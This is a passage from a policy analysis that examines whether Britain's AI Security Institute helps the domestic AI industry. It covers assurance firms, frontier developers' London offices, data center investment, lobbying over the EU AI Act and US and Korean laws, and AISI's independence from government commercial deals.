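Foreign laws may help British assurance firms more than AISI does. DSIT cites a study by British regulators suggesting that more customers look to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they seek assurance. If so, a British testing requirement would probably create more business than the institute's reputation does. In 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, proposed a three-year plan to make assurance standards mandatory. Ministers who fear that a testing law would drive frontier developers away could still require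 assurance for hospital or banking software, where that danger is much smaller.

### Whether AISI should support the sector

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British assurance firms in two ways. First, AISI would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard, so that new firms would not have to build their own tools and could hire people who already knew the software. Second, it would help write the requirements for firms that test AI in power grids and other critical systems, where the government may insist on a domestic supplier. Britain's national accreditation service would then certify firms that met these requirements, which could also help them win private contracts.

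They concede that this goes beyond AISI's job as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. They also worry about overstretching its technical staff, and say it should not become a research funder. The Social Market Foundation's proposal would have taken it in that direction by moving £10 million of its budget into seed funding for assurance technology. That is about a sixth of AISI's expected annual spending, excluding the new money announced in October.

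The certification plan may also be premature. In its roadmap, the UK government considered accrediting assurance firms and certifying their methods, but decided the market was not mature enough. Certifying a method too early could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. The government chose to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, along with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

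Supporting Inspect seems worthwhile because AISI has to maintain it for its own tests anyway. Writing purchasing requirements is riskier, since AISI would be shaping a market in which its contractors and former staff compete. AISI also could not solve one of the sector's main problems. Clients often refuse to show assurance firms how their systems work, and AISI can't pass its own access on to private companies.

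### Why American developers came to London

The main frontier developers were in Britain before AISI existed. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Anthropic registered a British company in January 2023, according to the Economics Observatory, three months before the government announced its AI taskforce. OpenAI announced a London office that June, when Sunak was already planning the Bletchley summit.

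AI companies' large expansion in London came well after the summit. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that they leased 130,000 square feet of offices there in 2024, 211,000 in 2025 and 565,000 in the first four months of 2026. If safety work had attracted them, some of this growth should have come soon after the summit. The timing fits the companies' own growth better, since most of them had far more money and staff in 2026 than in 2023.

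Anthropic's expansion in London is the best evidence of a link between safety leadership and domestic industry. In April 2026, the company announced an office there with room for 800 people, about four times its London staff. Its regional head, Pip White, praised Britain's businesses, its AI talent and "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety", CoStar reported. AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, published the same month, is very unlikely to have prompted the move, because companies usually take many months to find and lease an office that large.

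British officials had also been courting Anthropic after it quarreled with the US defense department over military uses of its models. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* describes proposals for a larger office and a second stock market listing in London. Officials planned to present them to Dario Amodei in late May, but Anthropic announced the office in April. Officials may have raised the proposals informally before then, or Anthropic may have been planning to expand anyway.

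Other companies talk mainly about talent. OpenAI cited British skills in machine learning and science when it said in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. It had about 30 researchers there and gave no investment figure, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). "It's all about talent," a property developer who lets offices to such companies told CNBC.

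OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin. Ireland has no comparable safety institute, but it is in the EU and taxes the profits of large multinationals at 15%, compared with 25% in Britain. Anthropic has also opened offices in Paris and Munich, which it described as hubs for commercial growth, policy work and partnerships. Germany takes part in the international network of safety institutes only through the EU. A country evidently does not need a safety institute to attract a frontier developer's office, though having one may help a city that already has the researchers.

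Foreign investment figures don't show a clear effect either. Britain attracted 51 AI projects from abroad in 2024, worth more than £15 billion and expected to create 6,500 jobs. That was a fifth of all such projects since 2019, slightly more than the sixth that an even spread over the six years would have given, though the Economics Observatory takes the share as a sign of growing confidence.

These offices bring experienced people to London, some of whom may later start companies or join AISI, but they also bid up the salaries that British-owned start-ups have to match. Revenue at companies that mainly sell AI rose by 9% in 2024, from £4.4 billion to £4.9 billion. Nearly all the sector's growth came from companies with broader businesses, and the largest gains were at Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta, all American-owned.

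### Data centers and the French comparison

Data centers depend more on electricity and planning permission than on a pool of researchers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a data center project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, beginning with 8,000 chips in north-east England. It paused the project on April 9, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) attributes the pause to expensive industrial electricity and uncertainty over copyright rules for AI training. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing.

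OpenAI was working closely with AISI throughout this period, but that did not prevent the pause. The pause somewhat supports ministers who say that regulation can drive investment away, but the rules at issue concerned copyright, not safety testing.

Nscale has since found other customers. Koopman (2026) reported in October, in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback*, that Nscale was discussing a second computing deal with Anthropic worth $45 billion. Nscale, a British company, would gain from the deal wherever it put the chips, and it also builds in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Nothing connects the deal to Britain's safety work.

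France, by contrast, made investment a central aim of its 2025 summit and gave safety less attention. Of the 109 billion euros that President Macron announced, the United Arab Emirates offered between 30 and 50 billion for a data center campus and the Canadian investor Brookfield offered 20 billion. Macron advertised France's plentiful nuclear electricity, which addresses the problem that OpenAI later complained of in Britain. The French total is about six times the value of the projects Britain attracted in 2024.

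Summit announcements are unreliable, though. The European Commission used the same meeting to launch InvestAI, a plan to raise 200 billion euros, including 20 billion for very large computing centers. When it invited bids for those centers in July 2026, it offered up to 10 billion euros of EU and national money and hoped private investors would add at least 20 billion. Brookings concludes that the public commitment had shrunk in 18 months. A fair comparison of Britain and France would count the data centers operating several years after each summit, but it is too early for that.

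### What the offices are worth in a dispute

The disputes of 2026 suggest that having the companies in London gives Britain very little bargaining power, whether or not safety work brought them there. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). Anthropic had announced its larger London office two months earlier. In September, the company launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first.

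Anthropic's expansion in London, which ministers have celebrated as a vote of confidence, may give the company more power over the British government than it gives the government over the company. The government could, in principle, put pressure on an employer of 800 people there, but it wants those jobs, and Anthropic could put its next office in Paris or Munich.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

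A domestic AI industry can also shape a country's safety policy. The clearest European case is from late 2023, when EU negotiators were deciding how to regulate foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for the models' developers. France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

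France had Mistral, a Paris start-up a few months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced more than $500 million in funding from German companies and other backers. Both had argued against strict rules for the models themselves. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022, so he knew how to reach the government.

The three governments got part of what they wanted. The law that negotiators agreed in December 2023 requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and summarize their training data, but exempts many open models from some of the documentation requirements. Stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, and no model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released reached the computing threshold for that class. The code of practice resembles what the three governments had proposed, except that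 it is backed by a law and fines.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably helped to soften the law, but their influence is hard to separate from that of American companies, which also lobbied, and from a general dislike of regulation in parts of the German government. Lobbying records and drafts from the three capitals would help to show how much each mattered. The law stayed binding, so two of the EU's largest governments could not simply impose the preferences of their national companies on the rest.

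The case for protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha soon looked weaker. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a 15 million euro investment. The deal annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American technology. Brookings now describes Mistral as increasingly reliant on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a customer and source of funding. Aleph Alpha gave up competing on large general models later in 2024.

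### Lobbying in the United States and South Korea

California, home to most of the leading American developers, has had a similar argument. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size. He began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed a lighter law that focused on disclosure and that Anthropic had endorsed.

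The companies have since begun funding election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state laws on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors stronger safeguards. Companies in a large AI industry therefore don't all agree on safety, though most of the money so far has gone toward opposing regulation.

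In South Korea, the government and its national champions are even closer. In 2025, President Lee Jae-myung appointed Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research arm, as science minister and recruited his senior AI adviser from Naver. Bae's ministry enforces the country's AI law and runs the competition to build national models, which LG and Naver both entered. It also promised companies at least a year without fines.

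The evidence of industry influence is mixed, although this looks like a clear case of it. Parliament had passed the law before Bae took office, and small companies had been asking for more time to prepare. The ministry also eliminated Naver from the competition in January 2026, so close ties did not guarantee favorable treatment. The case for undue influence would be much stronger if the ministry extended the grace period again while LG or Naver was failing to comply.

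### Commercial deals and AISI's independence

Britain has no national champion in frontier AI, but its government has commercial relationships with the companies AISI tests. In February 2025, the government announced AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. Its later agreement with OpenAI covers data centers, economic benefits and closer work with AISI. Anthropic has also worked on an AI assistant for public services with DSIT, the department that ran AISI until July 2026. In spring 2026, DSIT was therefore responsible for testing Anthropic's Mythos model while its staff were drafting proposals to attract the company to London.

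Khlaaf argued that safety evaluations need to be insulated from such partnerships. Even if nobody orders AISI to soften its findings, officials who want a developer to open an office have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. AISI has a similar reason, because it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

The government said in 2025 that its agreement with Anthropic was not exclusive and that it would seek similar ones with other leading developers (Fortune, 2025). This makes Britain less dependent on any one developer, but it does not answer Khlaaf's concern. If every frontier developer has a deal with the government, AISI cannot criticize any of them without commercial consequences.

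AISI's publications are a better defense against the charge that it protects the British government's commercial partners. It published unflattering results on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while both companies had agreements with the government. If AISI had been protecting them, it would probably have described these results more gently.

Outsiders still can't see what AISI chose not to publish. The move to the Cabinet Office separated AISI from the officials who had courted Anthropic, but it now shares a department with officials promoting AI in public services. A fixed deadline for publishing its main findings on every model would protect its independence better than another reorganization, though developers might then give it access to fewer models.
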